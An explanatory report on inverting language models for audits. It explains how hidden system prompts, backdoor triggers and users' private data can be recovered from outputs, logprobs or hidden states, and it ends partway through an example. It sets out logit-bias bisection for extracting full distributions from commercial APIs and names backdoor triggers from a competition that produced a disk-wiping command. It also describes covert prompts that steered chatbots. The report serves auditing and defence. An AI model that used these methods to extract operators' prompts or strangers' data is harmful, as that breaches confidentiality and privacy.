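# Recovering a language model's hidden input from its output: use in audits for secret system prompts, backdoors and leaked private data

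## What input inversion is and what an audit gains from it

Language model inversion means recovering a language model's input text from its output, or from numbers the model computed along the way. The input may be a user's question or the *system prompt*, the instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's words and that the user usually never sees. An *auditor*, someone with authority to examine the model, can use inversion to find out why it behaved as it did. An *attacker* can use the same methods without authority to copy a competitor's prompt or read a stranger's messages. The model whose input they are trying to recover is the *target model*.

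### From tokens to text

Before a language model processes any text, a program cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's open Llama 2 models, released in 2023, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and some newer models have more than 150,000. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at each token position, called the *hidden state* or activation. In the usual design, the hidden state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it.

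To choose the next token, the model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, write this vector as *h*. Multiplying it by a fixed matrix *W* gives the *logits*, ℓ = *Wh*, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

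pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The logarithms of these probabilities are the *logprobs*. The system then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

That last step discards a lot of information, since Llama 2 computes 32,000 probabilities and the reader sees only one token. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tested what the discarded probabilities contain. In each of 100 Wikipedia passages, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, then compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap, at increasing distances from the changed word. The difference could fade to nothing on a measure that gives most weight to the most likely tokens, but a bit-by-bit comparison of the probabilities still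 showed one. Traces of the old word remained, largely in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never pick. How much an auditor can recover therefore depends heavily on whether they have access to only the text, some or all of the logprobs, the hidden states, or the model's weights.

### Exact and functional inversion

If a model answers "Bogota", one might guess, as Morris and colleagues observe, that the question asked for the capital of Colombia. But the input could also have been a question about Colombia's largest city or the location of its Gold Museum, or a request to repeat the word "Bogota". Any of these would do for someone who only needs an input that produces "Bogota", but the original input can't be identified from the answer alone. The logits would help, since inputs that share this answer are unlikely to share all 32,000 scores behind it.

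*Exact inversion* recovers the actual input, token for token, while *functional inversion* finds any input that yields the same output, whether or not anyone used it. *Was it Slander?* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2024) defines both formally. Given a model *f* and an output *y* = *f*(*x*), exact inversion must return *x*. The looser version, called weak inversion, accepts any *x′* that makes the output at least as probable as the real input did, so that P(*y*|*x′*) ≥ P(*y*|*x*). The method in *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) is also functional. It treats all prompts that lead to roughly the same response as one set and accepts any member as a solution.

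Some members of that set don't look like anything a person would write. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) generated 100 responses to each of 100 ordinary prompts, then searched for other prompts that would make those responses as likely as possible. One original prompt asked the model to describe how stars form. When GPT-4 was shown the responses and asked to guess the prompt, it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The search returned a jumble of word fragments ending in "of stars efect". The researchers compared each candidate's distribution of responses with the original's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The jumble scored 4.4 and the readable paraphrase 16.3, so the jumble came closer to reproducing the original prompt's effect on the model.

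Evidence from text-only search suggests that finding a good functional solution does not help to find the exact one. Skapars and colleagues (2024) tried such a search on 30 short prompts from real chatbot conversations. Their most successful strategy copied the output into the input and added text around it that prompted the model to repeat it. This achieved weak inversion for 99% of the pairs and exact inversion for none. In a separate test, longer searches of up to 40 hours also failed to recover any prompt exactly.

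### Three audit questions

On a Wednesday in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the company promised to publish its prompts from then on. xAI did not disclose how the change had come about. Grok produced its own version of the offending instruction, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly warns against relying on it, because language models make things up. An auditor would want to know what hidden instructions shaped Grok's answers. A published prompt is only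 the operator's account of what the model receives, which an auditor can check against a prompt recovered from the model's outputs.

Such instructions can be less conspicuous than Grok's. *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) reported a case in which the effect was silence on a topic, which a user would have trouble noticing. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) discusses an Anthropic study in which experts worked with an AI agent whose system prompt secretly tilted it towards one option. The experts chose that option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Lasser points out that the task was fairly low-stakes and neutral, so the figure may not apply to matters on which people hold firm views.

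The next question is **which input makes this model misbehave?** It matters most for a *backdoor*, a conditional response that someone has planted in a model, for instance by tampering with its training data. The model acts normally until it receives a particular input, the *trigger*, and then produces the *target behaviour*. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 research competition, supplied a small model with planted backdoors. One trigger, the phrase "older filter then brands external", made the model output a command that overwrites a computer's disk with random data. Another, a string of 14 random-looking characters, produced a threat to manipulate the user. Ordinary testing would not find either trigger. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) recovered six of these triggers exactly, using SODA, a search algorithm that needs the model's weights. However, they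 gave the search the logits of the output, so the task is much harder for an auditor who does not yet know the target behaviour.

An audit can also check **whose data someone could recover from stored model records**. Companies may store their models' outputs, and sometimes the logits or hidden states as well. Skapars and colleagues tested the risk from stored outputs using 5,000 synthetic user messages of 15 to 24 tokens, which contained invented names, telephone numbers and passwords. Their search placed 139 private tokens correctly, including 9 from passwords and 15 from identity card numbers. That is less than 1% of the roughly 20,000 private tokens, and the search did not recover any complete message. The leak is small, but someone with a very large archive could still exploit it.

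*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) concludes that the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, are as sensitive as the original text. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) calls hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argues that storing them carries the same data-protection duties as storing the prompt. A company that deletes a user's messages but keeps the hidden states may still hold the information in those messages.

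### Known outputs and unseen failures

Some of these audits start from an existing output, and the auditor wants to know what caused it. This forensic question has one right answer. Others start before anything has gone wrong, and the auditor looks for misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

Skapars and colleagues illustrate the forensic case with an imaginary quiz model, TriviaLLM. A user complains in public that it told their family "Your face is ugly", but does not say what they typed. The developers cannot reproduce the insult. To distinguish a real fault from a made-up complaint, they must find the input or show that none exists. The researchers tried a few candidate inputs on GPT-2. A direct request for an insult gave the sentence a probability that rounded to zero. "Your face is pretty." gave it about six in a million. A string of English words and Japanese characters, found by their search,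 gave it 39%. So GPT-2 can produce the sentence, but the user surely did not type that string, so the result reveals next to nothing about what they did type. A similar string might well exist for an insult the user invented. The forensic question therefore calls for exact inversion. *GPT, But Backwards*, the workshop version of Skapars and colleagues' SODA paper, presents this kind of reconstruction as a complement to existing audits, useful for analysing incidents and perhaps for exposing fake reports.

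Functional inversion is enough for finding unseen failures, because any input that triggers a failure proves it is possible. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) showed how to search for such inputs without knowing the output in advance. The auditor writes a scoring function φ(*x*, *o*) over pairs of a prompt *x* and an output *o*, and an algorithm looks for a high-scoring pair in which *o* is the model's greedy continuation of *x*. If φ rewards only one fixed output, the algorithm looks for a prompt that produces it. The auditor can instead reward a property, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic continuation, which allows the search to find pairs that nobody anticipated. The researchers found strings of French words that GPT-2 continued in English and innocuous prompts about celebrities that it continued with abuse.

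Later work has made this kind of search far more effective. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues train separate models to propose prompts that induce a chosen behaviour. *BLOOM-WILT*, an automated auditing pipeline, raised the average presence of self-harm encouragement in the responses of one small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 51% to 100%. An unnatural input is still weaker evidence than one an ordinary user might type, because it shows that the model can produce a behaviour without showing that it is likely to.

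Backdoor audits fall partly into both categories. If the auditor does not know the target behaviour, the work starts as a search for unseen failures. Once the behaviour turns up, the auditor needs the actual trigger, because a garbled input that forces the same output is no evidence that anyone planted a backdoor.

### Where the idea came from

Jones and colleagues wanted to catch failures before deployment, and they used fixed-output reversal largely to test their search algorithm. When the target was a toxic phrase of three tokens, every algorithm they tried failed more than half the time, on models that were small even then.

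Morris and colleagues took up the problem later in 2023, motivated by commercial services that hide their prompts from users, and named it *language model inversion*. They trained a second model to predict the prompt from the target model's next-token probabilities, instead of searching for it. They argued that secret prompts make a model harder to scrutinise and regulate, but also that some prompts contain personal information that deserves protection.

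*GPT, But Backwards* (2025) combined the two lines of research. Skapars and colleagues kept the earlier score-guided search but wanted a score that only the true input could satisfy perfectly. Their 2026 revision describes input reconstruction as "a key primitive for auditing, attacking, and defending" language models. A primitive is a basic operation used to build larger procedures, and several audits can reuse this one to get from output back to input. The audits need different levels of accuracy. A close paraphrase of a system prompt may be enough to establish what the operator told the model to do, but a telephone number must be recovered exactly, because a number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else.

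### Scoring a recovery

Researchers mostly report three measures, usually on a scale from 0 to 100:

- *Exact match* is the share of inputs recovered perfectly, with every token right and in order.
- *Token F1* measures the overlap of individual tokens, regardless of order. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recovered tokens that occur in the true input) and recall (the share of true tokens that occur in the recovery).
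- *BLEU*, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, devised for judging machine translation, measures the overlap of word sequences, typically of one to four words, and penalises recoveries that are too short.

If the true input is "What is the capital of Colombia?" and the recovered input is "What is the capital of Peru?", six of seven tokens match, counting each word and the question mark as a token. Token F1 is 86, BLEU is about 64, and exact match is zero. The recovery is nearly right for an auditor who wants to know the form of the question, but a complete failure for one who wants to know the country.

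Real results show the same gap. On Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model, Morris and colleagues reached a token F1 of 78 and a BLEU score of 59, but recovered only 27% of prompts exactly. Their method had particular trouble with proper nouns. It turned a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship into one about a "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program", which scores fairly well on overlap even though the name is wrong.

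## What the auditor can see, and what each method assumes

The right recovery method depends on how much access the auditor has to the model and how much of the particular output anyone recorded. For example, the developers of the imaginary TriviaLLM have their model's weights, but their only record of the alleged insult is four words of text. An outsider who wants to read a chatbot's system prompt has no weights, but can question the chatbot thousands of times, and every answer depends on the same hidden text.

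### Access levels

At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only text. Anyone who uses a chatbot through its website is in this position, and so is an investigator with a screenshot of an old answer.

Many companies also sell access through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send prompts and set options. Two options matter for inversion. One returns logprobs, typically for only the few most likely tokens at each step. The other, *logit bias*, adds a number the customer chooses to a given token's logit before the model picks the next token. A large negative number stops the model from using that token, and a large positive number forces the model to use it.

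An auditor who can see the logprob of every possible next token has the whole next-token distribution. When they wrote *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all of these logprobs, so outsiders have to reconstruct the distribution from many queries.

Hidden states normally stay inside the system that runs the model, but an auditor may get them from a company's stored records or from a setup in which several computers run one model together and pass hidden states to each other.

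At the highest level of access, the auditor has the model's weights. They can run the model on any candidate input, read every logit and hidden state, and calculate gradients, which indicate how to change a candidate so that its output moves closer to the observed one. But if only the text of an old answer was saved, the auditor has no original logits to compare with a candidate's.

### What the main methods need

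Among the main methods, PTP (previous-token prediction, Suhail and colleagues) and O2P (output-to-prompt, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) work from text alone. L2T (logit-to-text), the learned inverter of Morris and colleagues, and PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences, Nazir and colleagues) work from logprobs. SipIt (Nikolaou and colleagues) and the gradient-based search of Słowikowski and Majewski work from hidden states. SODA (Skapars and colleagues) uses the weights to search for an input that matches either text or logits.

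| Method | What it reads | Weights | Training pairs of inputs and outputs | Outputs per hidden input | Input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | Text | Not needed | Text generated by the target model, plus a small set of real prompts | 1 | Not needed |
| O2P | Text | Not needed | 30,000 prompts | About 64 | Not needed |
| L2T | All logprobs for one token | Not needed | 2.33 million prompts | 1 | Not needed |
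| PILS | Some logprobs for each of up to 64 tokens | Not needed | About 2 million prompts | 1 | Not needed |
| SipIt | Hidden states at every input position | Needed | None | 1 | Follows from the number of hidden states |
| Gradient-based search | Last-layer hidden states | Needed | None | 1 | Follows from the number of hidden states |
| SODA | Text, or some or all logits | Needed | None | 1 | Needed |

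Some of these entries need qualifying. Suhail and colleagues say PTP needs no outside training data, but they fine-tune it on real prompts and the target model's responses. An auditor who uses SODA without knowing the input's length has to repeat the search for every plausible length, which multiplies the computation. L2T needs only one output if the auditor has access to the complete distribution. Otherwise, obtaining that distribution can take hundreds of thousands of queries.

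### Recovering unseen logprobs by bisection

Morris and colleagues showed how to rebuild the full distribution from an API that returns only text but accepts a logit bias. The auditor first sets the *temperature*, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so the model always outputs its most likely token. Then, for each token in the vocabulary, they find the smallest bias that makes the model choose that token instead. This bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit.

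Suppose the model would start its answer with "The", and the logit of "Peru" is 3.3 lower. The auditor tries a bias of 1 on "Peru", then 2, then 4. At 4 the output changes to "Peru", so the gap lies between 2 and 4. A bias of 3 fails and 3.5 succeeds, so it lies between 3 and 3.5. Each further query halves the interval, and this is why the procedure is called bisection, or binary search. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the gaps are all the auditor needs. If *b*ᵢ is the smallest sufficient bias for token *i*, with zero for the token that wins unaided, then

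pᵢ = exp(−bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−bⱼ)

Each halving adds one bit of precision, so the number of queries is roughly the vocabulary size times the number of bits. For Llama 2 at 16 bits, that is 32,000 × 16 = 512,000 queries for a single next-token distribution. At one query per second, this would take almost six days, but the searches for different tokens are independent, so an auditor can run many at once.

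Morris and colleagues tested bisection on a simulated API, using a copy of Llama 2 on their own machines. They compared it with sampling many answers and counting how often each token appears. Bisection produced useful logits with fewer queries, because random sampling almost never produces the unlikely tokens that carry much of the information.

All these queries must run against the same hidden input. This works for a system prompt, because the operator puts it in front of every question. The auditor can't use the procedure on another user's past message, because running the model on that message again would require already knowing what it said. The auditor then has only what the company stored.

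The search becomes much cheaper if the API also returns a few logprobs. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that shows the top five. They add a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which lifts them into the top five alongside the token that would have won anyway. If *y* stands for the logprobs that come back and *R* for the usual winner, the gap for each of the four tokens is

ℓ_R − ℓᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

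With logprobs, an auditor doesn't need binary search, because every query gives four exact gaps between logits. Covering Llama 2's vocabulary then takes 8,000 queries instead of 512,000. Without logprobs, Carlini and colleagues' best method searched for many tokens' logits in parallel and needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 10 for plain binary search.

Estimates for commercial models vary with the assumptions. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimates that the text-only method needs 800,000 queries for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. That figure uses a base-10 logarithm, but halving an interval of 100 down to one millionth takes about 27 queries per token, or 2.7 million in total. With top-five logprobs, the paper's estimate is 25,000 queries. The paper also reports that OpenAI's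 API gave slightly different probabilities when a query was repeated, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. Identifying which copy had answered raised the 25,000 estimate to 133,000.

### Why a few thousand logprobs are enough

The resources needed for all of these grow with the size of the vocabulary. Nazir and colleagues reduced them by proving that a model's output distribution contains no more independent numbers than its final hidden state. If the hidden state *h* is a list of *D* numbers, *D* + 1 logprobs carry all the information in the full set, however large the vocabulary.

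The proof starts from the formula for the logits, ℓ = *Wh*. Let *w*ᵢ be the row of *W* that belongs to token *i*, so that ℓᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h*. The logprob of the token is its logit minus a normalising term:

log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The normalising term is the same for every token, so it disappears when we subtract the logprob of some fixed reference token *r*:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

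The right-hand side is linear in *h*, so *D* different tokens give *D* linear equations for the *D* unknown numbers in *h*. If the equations are independent, they determine *h*, which determines every other logprob. The auditor needs the logprobs of these *D* tokens and of the reference.

An outsider doesn't know *W*, so they can't solve for *h*. They can only get *h* multiplied by an unknown matrix. The multiplication loses no information, and a learned inverter can be trained on the product just as well. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used *D* + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some sets of exactly *D* gave equations that were almost dependent.

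Carlini and colleagues had already checked the underlying fact on real models by collecting many full outputs from each model and counting the independent directions in them. In five of six open models, the count matched the known width of the hidden state to within one. For the small version of GPT-2, they counted 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. They also counted the directions for five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five results were correct.

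For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the theorem reduces the number of logprobs needed per distribution from 100,277 to about 4,600, so an auditor could read 21 successive distributions with fewer queries than one used to take. With bisection at 16 bits, one distribution takes about 74,000 queries instead of 1.6 million, and with top-five logprobs about 1,150 instead of 25,000. The figure of 4,600 comes from Finlayson and colleagues, who collected nearly 6,000 outputs from the model and saw the count level off between 4,600 and 4,650. They suspect the model's real width is 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would push the count up, so the true saving is probably a little larger. Carlini and colleagues know the exact width but agreed with OpenAI not to publish it.

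The saving makes inversion practical, but training an inverter for a closed model would still take too many queries. Nazir and colleagues trained PILS on about two million prompts, with 16 or more distributions for each. At 1,150 queries per distribution, that would take about 37 billion queries. They avoided these queries by running open Llama models themselves. An auditor of a closed model would have to train the inverter on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

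Finlayson and colleagues use the same fact to fill in the complete distribution. They first collect *D* full outputs, which they can combine to reconstruct any other. After that, each new full output takes only about 800 calls. The first stage costs an estimated $410 to $2,724 for GPT-3.5 Turbo with logprobs and about $16,000 without them, but one person can do it and share the result.

### Logits per token and length of output

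Skapars and colleagues measured how much different kinds of output help a search recover the input. They used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, and gave it random inputs of one to three tokens. In every test, SODA had access to the model's weights and ran for up to 1,000 steps per input. They varied only the number of output tokens SODA received and the number of logits it received for each token. The results below are the percentages of inputs SODA recovered exactly.

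| Logits seen per output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Top 1 | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| Top 5 | 19.5 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Top 10 | 34.7 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

A hundred tokens of text gave 16.7%. Adding the logit of each chosen token raised this to 69.0%, and one complete distribution, with no further text, gave 99.9%. The logits help because their values change with the input even when the chosen tokens stay the same.

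The fairest comparison holds the number of logits constant. Given 100 logits, SODA recovered 69.0% of inputs from the top logit of each of 100 tokens, 86.2% from the top 10 logits of each of 10 tokens, and 91.8% from the top 100 logits of a single token. An auditor who can get only a limited number of logits should therefore ask for more logits per token before asking for a longer answer. Extra text soon adds little. Going from 25 tokens to 100 raised text-only recovery by less than two percentage points.

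Most real prompts are far longer than one to three tokens, and output length matters more for longer prompts. Even when Nazir and colleagues gave their inverters full information at every step, the one that read 64 steps recovered about twice as many Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly as the one that read a single step. Parts of a prompt may not affect the answer until later in the text.

A handful of logits is also much less useful to an auditor without the weights. In a smaller version of their main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained inverters on truncated distributions. The BLEU score was 38.5 with all the probabilities, 21.4 with the top 1,000 (which held 98% of the total probability on average), and 4.6 with the top 10. SODA can use the weights to compute exactly what a candidate's top 10 logits should be and check for a match. A learned inverter must infer the prompt from the numbers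 alone, and it evidently relies on the long tail of unlikely tokens. The top-five logprobs that an API might return are therefore of little direct use to L2T, unless a logit bias lets the auditor extract the rest.

### What providers expose in late 2026

Commercial APIs have become more restrictive since most of these experiments, especially for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, the available parameters differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. OpenAI still lists token logprobs among the API's data types, but a given model may not support them.

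For GPT-5.4, OpenAI accepted a request for logprobs or a temperature setting only if the customer switched reasoning off. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra, reasoning is always on in that model and in GPT-6.1 Sol, but customers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 also lists an off setting. If the GPT-5.4 rule still applies, auditors can't get logprobs from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and can get them from the other models only with reasoning off.

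Bisection also needs a temperature of zero, so that the model always gives its most likely token. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to different providers, reports that OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature. *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, an unofficial guide from March 2026 that rates its own reliability as medium, lists the setting as unsupported on the earlier reasoning models o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tested many models concluded that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. Without a temperature of zero, each answer is a random draw, and the auditor would have to repeat every step of the search many times.

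Models that don't reason can allow more settings. In another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reported that one such model, gpt-5-chat-latest, accepted a temperature and a logit bias but not a request for logprobs. Morris and colleagues designed their bisection method for these conditions, so withholding logprobs would not have protected a prompt on that model from a patient attacker.

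Skapars and colleagues list Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's R1 among the services whose documentation offers token probabilities, but not Anthropic's Claude or xAI's Grok. A documented logprobs option would let an auditor collect the top few values, but PILS and L2T also need a logit bias or some other way to get values for less likely tokens.

Services that host open-weight models can offer far more access. The Weights & Biases chat API, for example, has options for logit bias, logprobs and top logprobs. An auditor can also download an open model and run it, which makes every method in the table possible in principle. If a company builds its chatbot on such a model and the chatbot's interface returns logprobs, the auditor can run SODA using those logprobs and the public weights. The prompt would have to be very short, because SODA's longest recoveries are 17 tokens.

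In late 2026, an outsider auditing a closed reasoning model such as GPT-6 Astra can count only on methods that work from text: PTP, O2P, or getting the model to repeat its instructions. Some OpenAI models may still return top logprobs when reasoning is switched off. L2T and PILS are realistic mainly on open-weight models, and only the developer or someone who runs the model themselves can use the methods that need hidden states.

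Restoring logprobs to reasoning models would not fully reverse this. The probabilities of the final answer depend on both the prompt and the hidden reasoning, which can differ each time. Skapars and colleagues argue that such intermediate text doesn't change their setting, because the model still turns input text into output text. But to compute the answer's logits for a candidate prompt, SODA would need the hidden reasoning as well.

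### Withdrawing access as a defence

Some of these restrictions are deliberate defences. In 2023, OpenAI stopped customers from combining logprobs with *echo*, which repeated the prompt in the output and so gave logprobs for every position in the prompt. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The attack targeted the model's final matrix *W* rather than hidden prompts, but it starts by extracting logits in the same way.

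Withdrawing only logprobs mostly makes the attack more expensive. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack cost about a tenth as much with both logprobs and logit bias as with logit bias alone, and suggested that providers could forbid using the two together. Finlayson and colleagues think high prices offer weak protection, because once someone has paid for the *D* building blocks, each new output needs a search over only *D* tokens. They think removing logit bias is effective, because they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But Carlini and colleagues suspect that other settings, such as an adjustable temperature, could leak the same information through repeated queries.

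Morris and colleagues wrote that the only foolproof protection is to return only text and set the temperature to zero. Their own bisection method works under those conditions if users can set logit bias, so that option would also have to be disabled. Even then the protection would not be foolproof, because SODA, which uses the model's weights, recovered 16.7% of its very short inputs from the output text alone.

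Withdrawing logit bias also inconveniences ordinary customers, who use it to block unwanted words or keep answers in a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop their attack and still let customers block words. Adding random noise to the logits would also stop the attack, but could make the model less useful.

Besides the chance to recover prompts, outside auditors lose a way to identify the model. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the set of outputs a model can produce depends only on *W* and identifies the model like a signature. In tests on successive training snapshots of Pythia-70M, a small open model, an output fitted the signature of its own snapshot but not those of the snapshots just before and after. An auditor could use the signature to check whether a company is secretly running someone else's model, even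 behind a hidden prompt, but the company could evade the check by retraining the model slightly.

The same measurements can reveal an unannounced change. If the logits for a fixed test question shift while the signature stays the same, either the hidden prompt has changed or the provider has retrained part of the model. If the signature changes as well, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. In a case like Grok's, outsiders could have used this method to detect that someone had altered the system, even if they could not read the new instruction.

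Finlayson and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this kind of access as a feature that builds trust. Skapars and colleagues, who are more concerned about private data and stolen prompts, advise providers to restrict it. Restriction affects almost only outsiders, because a developer's own auditors have the weights. A provider could restore logprobs for approved outside auditors only, but those auditors would then need the company's permission to check what it says about its system prompt.

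## Recovering the input from hidden states

Someone who has a model's weights and the hidden states from a conversation can often recover the prompt exactly, without training an inverter. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost certainly never produce the same hidden state. They built SipIt, a search that uses this fact to identify a prompt one token at a time.

### What the theorem covers

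A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. In this theorem, the input is a prompt *s*, which can be any sequence of tokens that fits in the model's context window. The output is *r*(*s*; θ), the final layer's hidden state at the last token, where θ stands for the model's weights. Training starts from random weights. With probability one over that random start, after any fixed number *T* of training steps,

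s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

A prompt can be recoverable from its hidden states even though many parts of a language model discard information. ReLU, a simple activation function, turns every negative number into zero, so −5 and −1 become the same. Normalisation layers remove a vector's overall scale, and attention averages vectors together. But there are only finitely many prompts, and they correspond to scattered points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two prompts *collide*, meaning that they give the same state, only if the model happens to merge their points.

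The theorem is about a model's hidden vector. In *Injective and Invertible LLMs*, a set of slides, Mencattini and Nikolaou, two of the paper's authors, distinguish this vector from two other things one might call a model's output, the next-token distribution and the sampled token. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the result to the distribution, which fits Nazir and colleagues' finding that the distribution normally determines the final hidden state. The result can't be extended to sampled text, because different prompts can share an answer, as the questions about Bogota do. Many readers took the theorem to be about answers, and according to a post on the Lozeve blog that explains the proof, thousands of people on X posted ChatGPT screenshots to "disprove" it.

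### Why collisions are so unlikely

A toy model has only two tokens and represents each by a single random number, *u* or *v*. The tokens collide only if *u* = *v*. On a graph with *u* on one axis and *v* on the other, these cases form a diagonal line. A line has no area, so a random point lands on it with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the weights that cause collisions in a real model likewise form a set of *measure zero*, meaning one with no volume, in the space of all possible weights.

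The proof relies on *real-analytic* functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and smooth activation functions are real-analytic. Adding, multiplying or nesting real-analytic functions gives another one, as does dividing by one that is never zero. A language model is a chain of such operations, so its hidden state is a real-analytic function of its weights. The zeros of a real-analytic function have measure zero unless the function is zero everywhere.

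For any two prompts, the researchers apply this to the squared distance between their states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The difference between the two prompts' last hidden states is zero exactly when the prompts collide. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that this difference isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, the weights can be chosen so that the last state is just the token's embedding (its initial vector) plus a vector for its position, with different sums for the two prompts. If the prompts differ earlier, one attention head can be set to carry the mismatched token's information to the last position. The weights that make this pair collide therefore have measure zero. Since there are finitely many pairs, the weights that make any pair collide also have measure zero, and weights drawn at random from a continuous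 distribution will miss them.

Training with gradient descent keeps the chance of a collision at zero, for any finite number of steps and any choice of training batches. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where *L* is the training loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, outside a set of measure zero, each step is locally reversible. It can therefore stretch and bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it to zero volume.

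### Assumptions and exceptions

The proof assumes exact real numbers, smooth components, randomly initialised weights, and step sizes between 0 and 1. The researchers also describe ways to build a collision by hand. If two tokens are given the same embedding, prompts that differ only in which of those tokens they use will collide. Giving two positions the same vector can also cause collisions if the remaining weights suppress other information about word order. The proof also doesn't cover quantisation, which rounds numbers to use fewer bits, or non-smooth activation functions such as ReLU. Models with these features lose the guarantee of injectivity but don't necessarily contain a collision, so the Lozeve post goes too far in concluding that they will not be injective.

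*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) adds several common training practices to the theorem's exceptions, including clipping gradients to a maximum size and updating weights in low precision. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover many of the models an auditor would meet, and the case that its conclusion holds for them depends on tests.

### Searching for collisions

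Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed text collection called the Pile. They compared the last-token states of every pair, about five billion comparisons, and counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none in any layer of the models they tested, which included the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families. For four other models, the smallest distances between any two prompts were:

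| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The exact values may be unreliable, because another comparison in the same paper gives Llama's final-layer minimum at full precision as 1.274 instead of 0.620. Both figures are far above the threshold.

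The gaps between hidden states grow from layer to layer, which Von Strauss attributes to the hidden states getting longer. In the Llama and Qwen models he measured, the gaps stay roughly constant with depth once he divides by that length. The slides instead interpret the growth as a sign that the model amplifies small differences between prompts.

A random sample might miss the most similar prompts, so Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts whose hidden states were closest to another prompt's and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, and neither it nor GPT-2 Small had a collision. The Lozeve post calls this a "sanity check" with a somewhat arbitrary threshold, which seems fair, because even Gemma's one-token prompts form 34 billion pairs and no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of the pairs of longer prompts.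 Still, the search focused on the prompts where a collision seemed most likely.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

SipIt works through the recorded states in order, all from the same layer, and relies on each one depending only on the tokens up to its position. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the hidden prompt *a b*:

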